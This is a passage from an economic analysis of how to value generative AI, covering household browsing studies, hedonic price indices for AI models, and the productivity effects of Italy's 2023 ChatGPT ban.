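If AI deteriorates quickly with use, people switch to it until half of them rely on it. At that point, someone who uses AI saves 0.5 units of effort but loses 0.5 because the product is worse, so they have no reason to switch back. Their partner also loses 0.5, and since half of all partners use AI, average welfare falls by 0.25, to 2.25.

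In the same model, AI can also help everyone. For tasks that nobody would do without AI, such as transcribing routine meetings, wide use raises welfare even if quality suffers. The harmful case depends on strong deterioration, which Baumann and colleagues assume but do not measure. Caoui compared models from 2024 and 2025 and found large improvements while AI-written text was already spreading online, so any deterioration had not yet outweighed other progress.

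### From campuses to chatbots

The size of the effect on TikTok should not be applied to AI. If AI's collective value had the same ratio to its individual value as TikTok's, the survey estimate of $172 billion a year would become a loss of about $75 billion. If AI followed the pattern for maps, it would remain a gain. Much AI use, such as checking a recipe or debugging a private project, resembles using maps, since nobody is left out when somebody else does it. Using AI for schoolwork or to compete for clients is more like the scholarship. No study has divided AI's measured value between these kinds of use.

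College students are also a poor guide to adults in general. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that older people may fear missing out less, and they doubt that a social media ban for adults would make sense, because many of the students benefited from the platforms. Some members of the team founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together, so they have a commercial interest in finding that people want collective limits.

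The distinction between individual and collective value also applies to AI, but an analyst has to decide who counts as "everyone". If the United States withdrew AI while other countries kept it, two American students competing for the same scholarship would both lose access to AI, so the collective valuation would fit them better. An American translator competing with translators abroad would lose access while those competitors kept it, like the one student who leaves TikTok while the others stay. The individual valuation would fit that case better.

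Someone who wants next year's model mainly because competitors will have it would lose little from a freeze, because nobody would get it. Bursztyn and colleagues found suggestive evidence of such preferences for other products. In a survey with hypothetical questions, a large share of consumers wanted companies to release new versions less often. But a new AI model could also benefit people who never use it, by lowering prices or speeding up research, which is much less true of a new phone.

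Researchers could measure both quantities for AI in small groups that already compete or work together, such as a school class or an office team. They could ask each member how much they would need to be paid to give up AI alone, and then how much they would need to be paid, or would pay, for the whole group to give it up. Researchers could carry out a ban in a class of thirty, unlike a campus-wide deactivation. They would also have to survey the people who depend on the group's work, such as a team's customers, who may object to slower work even if the team is happy with it.

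## Household time-use data

Using a free chatbot still takes time. Someone who could earn $20 in an hour but spends that hour online gives up $20. Economists can therefore treat the wage as the price of an hour of use, and study time-use records instead of sales figures.

Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow (2006) developed this method for the internet in *Valuing Consumer Products by the Time Spent Using Them*. In 2004 Americans spent about 0.2 percent of their consumer budgets on internet access, but around 10 percent of their leisure time online. A demand curve based on access fees alone would leave out this time, which was most of what they gave up to use the internet.

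Goolsbee and Klenow start from "full income", which is what a person could earn by working every available hour. They count both the access fee and the hours spent online, valued at the wage, as spending from that income. They then estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily people substitute other activities for the internet. Going online takes a lot of time per dollar, so it is relatively expensive for people with high wages, who should spend less of their leisure on it. The size of this difference gives σ.

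In a simplified version of the model, a person who spends a share *s* of full income on the internet gains:

gain as a share of full income = (1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1)) − 1

Suppose someone is awake for 112 hours a week and spends 7 of them online for leisure, so *s* is 6.25 percent. If σ is 1.5, the internet is worth 13.8 percent of full income. If σ is 3, which means other pastimes are much closer substitutes, it is worth 3.3 percent. A straight-line demand curve with an elasticity of 1.5 gives only about 2.1 percent, so the shape of the curve matters as much here as it did for telephones.

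Goolsbee and Klenow put the surplus at around 2 percent of full income, or several thousand dollars a year per user, about ten times their estimate from spending data alone. The higher estimate assumes that high and low earners have similar tastes, since otherwise a difference in their time online is weak evidence about price. It also assumes that people can choose their working hours, so that an hour of leisure is worth what they could have earned in it.

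Valuing a product by the time people spend using it can understate the value of products that save time. A chatbot that answers a question in ten seconds would seem less valuable than one that takes ten minutes to give the same answer. At the end of 2024, ChatGPT accounted for only 0.4 percent of the time American households spent browsing on their home computers. To value a time-saving product, researchers have to look at how the rest of people's time use changes.

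### Browsing before and after ChatGPT

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. The records came from Comscore, a company that gives households software and other perks in return for letting it track their browsing. The main comparison covers 42,886 households before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

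The researchers used a language model to label about 160,000 websites as productive, leisure or mixed. Productive sites include those for shopping, studying and looking for work. Facebook counts as leisure and YouTube as mixed.

Comparing households that tried ChatGPT with those that did not would be misleading, because someone who has just lost a job may both start using ChatGPT and spend more time on job sites. Blank and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a variable that affects whether a household adopts ChatGPT but does not otherwise affect how its browsing changes. Their instrument was the share of a household's 2021 browsing spent on sites that ChatGPT could largely replace, such as Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet.

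Households with one standard deviation more of this exposure were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have tried ChatGPT by the end of 2024. Their leisure browsing had also grown by about 4 percent more since 2022, while their productive browsing had grown no faster. If ChatGPT caused all of the extra growth, that growth must have come from the extra 2.5 households in every hundred that adopted it. Dividing one effect by the other (0.029 ÷ 0.019, before rounding) gives an increase of about 151 log points in an adopter's leisure browsing, or growth to 4.5 times its earlier level. The estimated change in productive browsing was 1 log point, or about 1 percent.

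This division magnifies errors. If something else explained half of the 4 percent, the estimated effect of ChatGPT would also fall by half. Several of the most exposed sites are used for schoolwork, and 2021 was an unusual year for schools, so exposed households may have had other reasons to change their habits by 2024. Blank and colleagues controlled for the broad types of site each household visited and found no significant difference in trends in the year before ChatGPT's release. These checks help, but they could easily miss a difference of a few percent.

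The estimates are also very imprecise. The 95 percent range for leisure browsing runs from an 11 percent increase to an eighteenfold increase. For productive browsing, the central estimate is roughly no change, but the range runs from a 64 percent fall to nearly a tripling. Among low-income households, the estimate implies that leisure browsing grew to about 93 times its earlier level, which is too large to take literally.

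The size of the main effect is also hard to believe. Total browsing rose by an estimated 124 log points, to about 3.5 times its earlier level. In 2021, leisure sites other than adult ones took only about 12 percent of browsing time. Multiplying that time by 4.5 would raise total browsing by around 40 percent, and even if counting adult sites doubled the leisure share, the total would not double. Averages of logarithms need not add up exactly, but a gap this large is a reason to trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

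Other analyses of such data give different results. When Blank and colleagues simply compared adopters with non-adopters, productive browsing rose more than leisure browsing (54 log points against 39). In an earlier version of the paper, which measured exposure over a different twelve months, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2025) reported that adopters spent less time on productive activities. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, also used Comscore data but followed households from the time they adopted a chatbot. After adoption, households visited more websites and briefly used search engines more. That design is more easily confounded by events such as a job search, which would lead someone to start using a chatbot and visit more sites in the same week.

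### From browsing time to productivity

Time spent on productive sites did not fall, so the records do not directly show anyone saving time on chores. Blank and colleagues infer the saving by assuming that people who spend much more time online would otherwise spend some of the extra time on productive tasks. If they don't, the researchers reason, they must be getting those tasks done faster.

To estimate how much productive browsing should have risen, they used rain. In wet weather people stay in and browse more. When rain raised total browsing by 1 percent, productive browsing rose by 0.931 percent and leisure browsing by 1.374 percent. Productive browsing therefore grows 0.68 times as fast as leisure browsing (0.931 ÷ 1.374). The calculation is then:

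expected rise in productive browsing = 0.68 × 151 = 102 log points

actual rise = 1 log point

gap = 101 log points, a factor of about 2.76

A factor of 2.76 is a gain of 176 percent, the top of the published range. It assumes that ChatGPT doesn't improve leisure. If ChatGPT also makes leisure browsing better, for instance by finding films people enjoy more, this could explain some of the extra leisure, and productivity would explain less of it. How much less depends on η̄, a measure of how slowly people tire of spending more time on an activity, averaged across activities. The researchers couldn't estimate η̄ from browsing records, so they tried several values. The table gives some of their results.

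| Assumed η̄ | No gain for leisure | Leisure gains a quarter as much | Leisure gains half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 176% | 174% | 174% |
| 0.90 | 176% | 85% | 76% |
| 1.00 | 176% | 34% | 29% |
| 1.07 | 176% | 1.7% | 1.5% |

Blank and colleagues chose 0.90, roughly the midpoint of the values their model allows. This gives the range of 76 to 176 percent. With 1.00, the bottom of the range would be 29 percent. The range also leaves out sampling error. With uncertainty about leisure browsing alone, the 176 percent figure could be anywhere from about 6 to about 600 percent.

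The percentages in the table are not increases in the speed of productive tasks, although it would be easy to think so. Blank and colleagues label them "scaled" gains. If ChatGPT makes tasks (1 + δ) times as fast, the scaled gain is:

scaled gain = (1 + δ)^(1 − η) − 1

Here η is η̄ adjusted for productive tasks, or 0.931 × η̄. With η̄ at 0.90, the exponent is 0.16, which greatly shrinks large numbers. Once the scaling is undone, 76 percent corresponds to a speed about 32 times as high, and 176 percent to one about 519 times as high. At those speeds, an hour of online chores would take between seven seconds and two minutes.

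Every combination in the table implies at least about a 23-fold increase in speed. Even the 1.7 percent in the bottom row means working almost ninety times as fast. In Blank and colleagues' example of fixing a leaking faucet, ChatGPT might replace 20 to 30 minutes of browsing with under two minutes. That is a ten- to fifteenfold gain on a task that suits a chatbot unusually well, and the average for all online chores must be far lower. Either the increase in leisure browsing is much too large or the model does not describe how people use the internet.

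Most accounts of the study omit this distinction. Stanford University (2026) reported that generative AI helps people do digital chores 76 to 176 percent more efficiently. Blank and colleagues themselves compare that range with gains of roughly 25 to 56 percent in workplace experiments, although the workplace figures are not scaled. In *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, Schubert accepts that the assumptions can be debated but argues that they almost always imply very large gains. That is true of the model, but gains this large are a reason to doubt it.

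### What a saved hour is worth

Suppose the true increase in speed were nonetheless 76 to 176 percent, and a household spends five hours a week on productive tasks online, with one adult who earns $38.10 an hour. That wage was the average for American private-sector employees in November 2026, according to official figures in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

If tasks that take 5 hours a week are done 76 percent faster, they take 5 ÷ 1.76 = 2.84 hours, which saves 2.16 hours a week or 112 hours a year. If they are done 176 percent faster, they take 1.81 hours, which saves 166 hours a year. At the full wage, these savings are worth about $4,280 and $6,320 a year.

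Few economists would value time saved outside work at the full wage, because people pay tax on what they earn and many can't work an extra hour whenever they like. The US Department of Transportation's formula uses half of what a typical household makes per hour, according to KUOW's *What Is Your Time Worth*. In *The Value of Time in the United States*, Goldszmidt, List and colleagues (2020) used experiments on customers of the ride-hailing company Lyft to estimate a value of about $19 an hour, or 75 percent of the average wage after tax.

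Official values of time also differ. For 2026, Caltrans, California's transport department, compares $16.45 for an hour of a transit passenger's time in the state's model with $21.80 under federal guidance for local personal trips. The table uses these two values, the full wage, and $5 for someone who would otherwise have been scrolling idly. It also includes a gain of 25 percent, the low end of the workplace studies.

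| Value of an hour | Tasks 25% faster | 76% faster | 176% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $260 | $560 | $830 |
| $16.45 | $860 | $1,850 | $2,730 |
| $21.80 | $1,130 | $2,450 | $3,610 |
| $38.10 | $1,980 | $4,280 | $6,320 |

Raising the assumed speed gain from 76 to 176 percent increases the estimated value of chatbots to this household by about half, while raising the value of time from $5 an hour to the full wage multiplies it by more than seven. If chatbots make the household's tasks 76 percent faster and withdrawing them would prevent $2,000 a year in expected harm to it, the withdrawal passes a cost-benefit test at California's value of time but fails at the federal one.

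The dispute over scaling matters less in dollars than in percentages, because a household can't save more than the five hours a week it spends on these tasks. Even if chatbots made the tasks instantaneous, the saving at $21.80 an hour would be about $5,670 a year. Each improvement also leaves less time for the next one to save, which limits the loss from a freeze. If today's model makes tasks 76 percent faster and next year's would make them 176 percent faster, a year's freeze would mean 54 fewer hours saved, worth about $1,170.

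The limit covers only tasks the household already does. If the household did more of these tasks and still spent five hours a week on them, which is closer to what Blank and colleagues observed, a 76 percent increase in speed would be worth the equivalent of 2.8 hours a week instead of 2.2. If a model let people do something entirely new, data on their existing chores couldn't be used to measure that added value.

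These figures are far higher than the amounts most people give in surveys. The median AI user in March 2026 wanted $11.48 to give up chatbots for a month, or about $138 a year. That is $1.23 for each of the 112 hours saved in the example. The typical user may save much less time than the example assumes, or may put little value on the time saved. The survey answers were also hypothetical and may be too low.

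### Phones, early models and idle hours

Blank and colleagues had no data on phone use or households' offline activities. Productive browsing did not fall, so the extra hours of leisure on the computer must have replaced some other activity. If someone switched from watching videos on a phone to watching them on a laptop, the data would show an increase in leisure even though that person had gained almost nothing.

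The labels add another source of error. UCLA Anderson Review notes that a Google search counts as productive even if the person is looking for cat videos. Adopters' share of browsing time on search sites fell by about 18 percentage points, the clearest sign that ChatGPT was replacing other browsing. Some of the searches it replaced were surely for chores, but nobody knows how many.

Multiplying the household estimate by the number of AI users would also be a mistake. The instrument captures the effect on households that adopted ChatGPT because of what they were already doing online, and those households probably had the most to gain. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised their estimate. By the end of 2024, only 16 percent of households had ever opened ChatGPT on a home computer, with much higher rates among younger and richer households.

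Home browsing data also omit time saved at work, which does not always increase output. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) surveyed workers and found that AI increased the share of work time that users spent on leisure by 1.3 percentage points. Workers benefit from an easier day, but productivity statistics would miss that benefit.

The Facebook deactivation experiment suggested that more leisure is not always better for people. The share of browsing time that adopters spent on gaming sites rose by about 10 percentage points. An analyst who values each added hour of leisure at $21.80 assumes that people spend it well. But someone who saves an hour on a tax form and wastes it on a game has still avoided an hour of tax forms, and many people would pay something for that alone.

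The most serious limit for assessing a freeze is that the records end in 2024 and the comparison is between having ChatGPT and not having it. Researchers could use newer records to test whether households' browsing changed when a stronger model replaced a weaker one. Everyone tends to get a new model at about the same time, so researchers would again have to compare households by how useful the model was likely to be to them. With effects of a few percent at most, they would probably need many more than 42,886 households.

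## Hedonic price indices for AI models

Economists can also use prices to measure how much AI models improve from one generation to the next. For decades they have tracked the price of computers at a fixed level of quality, and several teams have recently done the same for AI.

The simplest approach is a matched-model index, which follows the price of each unchanged product over time. This works for milk but works badly when quality improves through new products, which have no earlier price to compare with.

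A hedonic price index holds quality constant by relating prices to measured characteristics. The theory comes from the economist Sherwin Rosen, who in 1974 described the market for a varied product as a schedule that attaches a price to each combination of characteristics. For AI models, an analyst can estimate the schedule with a regression:

log(price) = constant + β × capability + month effect

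The coefficient β measures the price premium for a more capable model over a less capable one on sale in the same month. The month effects form the index because they measure how the price of a model of given capability changes over time.

### Better models at the same price

Suppose a company releases one model a year. Each model is one point more capable than the last and launches at $10 per million tokens, and its price then falls by 5 percent a year. Suppose also that across the rest of the market, a model costs 50 percent more for each extra point of capability.

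| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (capability 1) | $10.00 | $9.50 | $9.03 |
| Model B (capability 2) | | $10.00 | $9.50 |
| Model C (capability 3) | | | $10.00 |
| Average price (geometric mean) | $10.00 | $9.75 | $9.50 |
| Average capability | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Matched-model index | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| Hedonic index | 100 | 80 | 63 |

The matched-model index falls by 10 percent in two years, the same as each model's own price. The hedonic index also accounts for the gain in capability. The average model in 2026 costs $9.50 and is one point more capable than the average model in 2024. Since each extra point goes with a 50 percent higher price, a model of 2024 quality should cost $9.50 ÷ 1.5 = $6.33 in 2026, 37 percent less than in 2024.

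That result depends heavily on the premium. If prices rose only 20 percent with each point of capability, the same three models would give a fall of 21 percent.

### Forty percent a year, or seven

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applies both methods to the prices that software developers pay for AI models. The data include 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models, mostly from archived web pages.

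Zhu measured capability with 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. No benchmark covers every model, and the best models eventually get nearly everything right on the older ones. Zhu therefore borrowed a method that education researchers use to compare students who sat different exams. If a model answers a share *s* of a benchmark's questions correctly, then:

log(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)) = discrimination × (capability − difficulty) + error

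Each benchmark has a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Ten "anchor" benchmarks, which both older and newer models have taken, put the generations on a single scale. Zhu then ran the price regression on the 500 models that had both prices and scores, using a rolling thirteen-month window so that the premium for capability could change over time.

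Between January 2025 and July 2026, the hedonic index fell by 0.51 a year in log price (95 percent range 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40 percent a year, since e^(−0.51) = 0.60. Matched-model indices fell by only 0.07, or 7 percent.

The average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7 percent a year, so the entire fall in quality-adjusted prices came from rising capability, as in the example. Official statistics could easily miss this fall, because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the matched-model method to track software prices in its consumer price index.

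The fall was also uneven. Half of it came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano first appear in the data. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall. Starting the calculation one month later lowers the annual rate from 0.51 to 0.43. Extending the calculation to August 2026 raises the rate to 0.73, but Zhu left August out because its prices came from a different source.

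### How much better is a better model?

AI developers sometimes train models on benchmark questions, often by accident. A newer model can then score higher without being more useful, and a hedonic index would record a fall in price that buyers never experienced.

Zhu tested for contamination by checking whether models from different years with the same overall capability scored differently on a benchmark. Six of the nine anchor benchmarks that allowed the test showed such differences. Contamination would produce this pattern, but other differences between models from different years could too. Zhu then recalculated the index without those six benchmarks.

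Capability scores are also uncertain, and Zhu handled this in three ways. The first, used for the main estimate, takes twenty random draws from each model's range of plausible scores. Because the draws don't depend on prices, they weaken the measured link between price and capability. The second, regression calibration, moves uncertain scores towards the average for models that entered in the same month. The third treats every score as exact.

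| Annual fall in log price (95 percent range) | All ten anchors | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws (main estimate) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Scores treated as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

The central estimates of the price fall run from 0.34 to 0.89, or 29 to 59 percent a year. Each is at least four times the matched-model rate, so Zhu's conclusion that matched models miss most of the fall looks fairly safe. The size of the fall is much less certain. Without the six benchmarks, two of the three ranges include zero.

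Removing the six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but it greatly reduced the price premium for capability. With scores treated as exact, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 2.7 times as much on the original scale and 1.6 times as much on the new one. Two sets of benchmarks can therefore rank models almost identically but disagree on how far apart they are. A government weighing a freeze needs to know how much better next year's model would be, and benchmarks measure that less reliably than they rank models.

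All these figures are prices per token. Reasoning models may write thousands of extra tokens before they answer, so a task can become more expensive while tokens get cheaper. Zhu tried to calculate a price per completed task by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on a set of tests. Depending on the months and method, the main estimates ranged from a fall of 0.48 a year to a rise of 0.79, and every 95 percent range included zero. The token counts were the weak point because they came from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. Zhu reported a per-task result in an earlier version of the paper but later withdrew it.

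### Why other estimates are higher

Zhang and colleagues, whose demand estimates also come from OpenRouter, found that quality-adjusted prices fell 71 percent a year between February 2024 and October 2026. Besides capability, their regression controls for speed, the amount of text a model can take in, whether it is a reasoning model and whether its weights are public. It gives more weight to models that developers use more.

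Weighting by use is a likely reason why their figure is so much higher than Zhu's. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, Zhu found a fall of 1.94 a year in log price without weights and 3.07 with them, apparently because developers moved towards the models whose quality-adjusted prices were falling fastest. The longer period does not explain the difference, since Zhu found a fall of only about 0.25 a year in a single regression on February 2024 to July 2026.

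The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has its own index, which fell by 80 percent in two years, according to André, Bétin and colleagues (2025) in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*. Zhu dates the fall to between March 2023 and January 2025, which makes it about 58 percent a year. The index combines text, image and audio models using an assumed pattern of demand. The OECD measures the quality of text models with a weighted average of a few benchmarks and adjusts prices for the hidden tokens of reasoning models, according to the method note for its *AIKoD data*.

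The highest estimates of price decline come from threshold studies, which pick a benchmark score and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. The research group Epoch AI did this in 2025 for six benchmarks and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. One threshold was the original GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by May 2024 a version of Google's Gemini matched its score for $0.13. But that score was 33 percent on a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing gives 25 percent, so few buyers would have paid for science answers of that quality.

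*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measured the cost of reaching a given score instead of the price per token, and found that it has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023 across five benchmarks. A summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), adds that the cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the cost of a given level of benchmark performance falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

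| Estimate | Period | Prices counted | Held constant | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | January 2025 to July 2026 | All models equally | The model itself | 7% |
| Zhu, hedonic | January 2025 to July 2026 | All models equally | Capability | 40% (29% to 59%) |
| André and colleagues | March 2023 to January 2025 | Assumed pattern of demand | Benchmark average | 58% |
| Zhang and colleagues | February 2024 to October 2026 | In proportion to use | Capability, speed and other features | 71% |
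| Roodman and Bye | Since 2023 | Cheapest route only | A benchmark score | 92% |
| Epoch AI | Late 2021 to early 2025 | Cheapest model only | A benchmark score | 89% to 99.9% |

Threshold studies track the cheapest model that meets a given capability level at each moment, but most buyers are not using that model. A company that has tested a model and built a product around it may not switch whenever a cheaper one appears. Even the lowest prices at a given capability level fell more slowly in Zhu's data than in the threshold studies. The price of the cheapest model above the middle of the January 2025 capability range fell about 37 percent a year, and the price of the cheapest in its top quarter fell 57 percent. Different periods and thresholds may account for the rest of the gap.

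### What a freeze would stop

If a government stopped companies from releasing new models, quality-adjusted prices could still fall, but only through price cuts on existing models. On Zhu's main estimates, the fall would then be 7 percent a year instead of 40 percent.

Suppose customers spend $1 billion a year on AI. If prices fall steadily by 40 percent over the year, they average 78 percent of their starting level, so the same purchases cost $783 million and customers save $217 million. Under the freeze, prices fall by 7 percent and customers save $34 million. The difference, about $180 million, is their loss in the first year. The other estimates give the following losses, with the same 7 percent fall under the freeze.

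| Fall per year without the freeze | First-year loss per $1 billion of spending |
|---|---|
| 29% (Zhu, lowest) | $120 million |
| 40% (Zhu, main) | $180 million |
| 59% (Zhu, highest) | $300 million |
| 71% (Zhang and colleagues) | $390 million |
| 92% (Roodman and Bye) | $610 million |

The 7 percent figure is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues found that the prices of existing models fell by 14 percent a year when they counted every model equally, but rose by about 11 percent when they weighted by use, because two popular models ended their introductory discounts. All these rates come from a period when a strong new rival appeared almost every other week. If nobody could release a better model, companies might compete harder on price, or they might feel less pressure to cut prices because no newcomer would be about to take their customers.

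A freeze on stronger models alone would stop much less of the fall in prices. Zhu calculates that GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini accounted for most of the September 2025 drop, and GPT-4.1 nano and mini for nearly all of a smaller drop in May. These small, cheap OpenAI models were well below the best available at the time, so a government that capped capability at today's level could still allow new models like them. Threshold studies mostly measure progress that such a cap would permit, because they track the price of reaching a score that some model has already reached. This progress might slow after a while under such a cap, because developers often train smaller models on a stronger model's answers.

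### Why the index is not a measure of welfare

The savings in the table cannot exceed $1 billion, because people cannot save more than they spend. The survey estimates of consumer surplus were more than ten times AI companies' revenue. A price index cannot measure value on that scale because it revalues only what people already buy.

Zhu cites Ariel Pakes, who showed in 2003 that a hedonic index gives an upper limit on the change in the cost of living. When prices are falling, buyers therefore gain at least as much as the index implies. Someone who spent $100 on AI last year and can get the same quality for $60 today is at least $40 better off. They may gain more, because they could instead spend the $100 on a model they prefer.

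The gain also has an upper limit if people's circumstances and tastes stay the same. Suppose the price of a unit falls from $1 to $0.60 and a customer who used to buy 100 units now buys 150. The customer saves $0.40 on each of the first 100 units. The extra 50 were worth less than $1 each, or the customer would have bought them before, so they add at most $0.40 each. The total gain is between $40 and $60.

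For AI, this range is too wide to be useful. Zhang and colleagues report that weekly use on OpenRouter grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, so the upper limit would be nearly 14,000 times the lower one. Much of that growth came from new customers and new kinds of software, which would have increased use even at constant prices.

The index also misses the value of being able to do something no earlier model could. Suppose a new model is one point more capable than any before it and costs exactly 50 percent more than the previous best, which fits the existing price schedule. The index does not move, even if a laboratory can use the model to solve a problem worth $1 million that no earlier model could solve. This is one reason the flat index in early 2026 does not show that a freeze in those months would have caused no loss of welfare.

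Other errors can make the index too optimistic. Zhu used list prices, which leave out bulk discounts and private contracts, so the prices companies paid may have fallen faster or more slowly than list prices. Some AI companies also sell below cost. When investors fund a price cut, a full account would subtract their loss from the customers' gain.

A higher benchmark score may also be worth little in practice. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes a November 2026 test of six models on the organization's own work tasks. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

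The value of extra capability also depends on the task. When better models come out, buyers in some fields quickly abandon the old ones. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model loses half its share of programming use in about nine weeks and half its share of role-play in seven months, while its share of translation does not decline. Translators would probably lose much less from a freeze than programmers would, yet an index applies the same premium for capability to both.

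### From an index to a foregone benefit

Suppose a law firm uses AI to review 1,000 contracts a month. For each contract, it pays $0.50 for tokens and $10 for a lawyer to check the result. Next year's model would cost $0.40 per contract and make fewer mistakes, so checking would cost only $4. Without that model, the firm would forgo savings of $6.10 per contract, or $6,100 a month, of which only $100 comes from the lower token bill. A hedonic index would add something for the better quality, but even if it treated the whole current token bill as saved, the estimated saving would be $500 a month.

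The error can also go the other way. If next year's model were 13 times cheaper but needed just as much checking, the cost of a contract would fall from $10.50 to $10.04, or about 4 percent. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article similarly argued that the full cost of dependable work, including retries and human approval, is probably falling much more slowly than the cost of reaching a benchmark score.

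To estimate the forgone benefit, an analyst would therefore need the full cost of finishing the work with each model, including failed attempts and people's time. For work that people already do, the loss from a freeze is the difference in this cost between the models, multiplied by the amount of work. For work that only the new model makes worthwhile, the loss is what people would pay for the result minus what it would cost them. An index does not measure the amount of work or what people would pay for new results.

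Zhu's index, like the demand estimates from OpenRouter, leaves out chatbot subscribers and free users, so the analyst would need separate evidence on them. A subscriber who gets a better model for the same $20 a month may gain a lot, but the price developers pay for that model does not show how much.

AI companies could collect much of this information. They often keep selling an old model after releasing a new one, and Zhang and colleagues found that they typically stop serving a version about sixteen months after its release. During that overlap, a company could offer randomly chosen customers a discount to stay on the old model, then record how many accept and what their finished work costs. The discount needed to persuade a customer to stay would measure how much that customer values the upgrade, including for uses that no benchmark covers.

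## Bans and withdrawals as natural experiments

Governments and technical faults sometimes cut off AI for everyone in a country, or for all of a company's customers at once. These sudden losses are the closest thing to a withdrawal that economists can observe. People lose a tool they already use, and many of their colleagues lose it on the same day. Researchers can observe how people respond rather than ask what payment they would accept to go without AI for a month. Researchers also don't have to compare people who chose to use AI with people who did not, a comparison that complicated the study of household browsing.

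Researchers still cannot see what the same people would have done if they had kept AI. The usual solution is a difference-in-differences comparison, which uses a similar group that kept access. Suppose the average developer in Italy and France made these numbers of code contributions a week around an Italian ban:

| | Before the ban | During the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10.0 | 9.0 | −1.0 |
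| France | 8.0 | 7.6 | −0.4 |
| Difference | | | −0.6 |

French contributions also fell, perhaps because of Easter. If Italy would have changed by the same amount as France without the ban, Italians would have made 9.6 contributions a week, so the ban reduced contributions by 0.6 a week, or about 6 percent. This method removes the effects of lasting differences between the countries and of anything that affected both equally. It does not remove the effect of an event that affected only Italy in the same month, so researchers check whether contributions in the two countries moved together before the ban.

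### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service on April 28, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 developers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered.

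The 50 percent refers to software releases by developers who listed an employer or other organization. Their chance of releasing a version of their software on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.4 percent. The standard error was 0.5 points, so the true fall could be anywhere from about 9 to 91 percent. Three broader measures of these developers' activity did not change significantly, and neither did any measure for developers without a listed organization. Over the next three working days, the estimated drop in releases shrank to 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

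Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the developers had probably lost time finding ways around the ban. An index of Google searches about VPNs, which can disguise a user's location, rose by 52 points out of 100 on the first working day. If that lost time explains the drop, the estimate measures the disruption from evading the ban and provides little evidence about the value of ChatGPT.

The same researchers replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 developers over four working days on each side of the ban. The chance that an Italian developer did any productive work on GitHub on a given day rose by about 3 percent, with a 95 percent range from a 4 percent fall to a 9 percent rise.

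Developers with newer accounts, opened in 2017 or later, seemed to do better without ChatGPT. They were about 8 percent more likely to do productive work on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced developers became less likely to close issues, which are reports of bugs and other requests. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested many outcomes, so some would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the rise in accepted changes remained clearly significant, but the other two results became doubtful.

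Kreitmeir and Raschky explain newer developers' extra output by arguing that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code, and beginners were slow to notice. They cite a test in which 52 percent of its answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect. ChatGPT may also have distracted people, or newer developers may have worked longer. The paper's estimate of their working hours, based on the times of their activity, rose by about 16 percent. If they needed more hours to cope without ChatGPT, they gave up free time to produce the extra output. But more activity would also make the working day look longer in these records, so it is hard to tell whether longer hours caused the extra output or the reverse.

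*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban, four during it and four after. It counted new projects, changes to code and proposals for changes. Italians made 6.4 percent fewer of these contributions during the ban, with a 95 percent range of about 2 to 10 percent. Contributions from the newest quarter of developers fell 15.2 percent and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned.

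| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Time covered after the ban began | 5 working days | 4 working days | 8 weeks |
| Main measure | Chance of a software release in a day | Chance of productive work in a day | Contributions in a week |
| Overall effect | About −50% for two days, in one group | No significant change | −6.4% during the ban |
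| Newer developers | No significant change | +8%, doubtful after correction | −15.2% during the ban |

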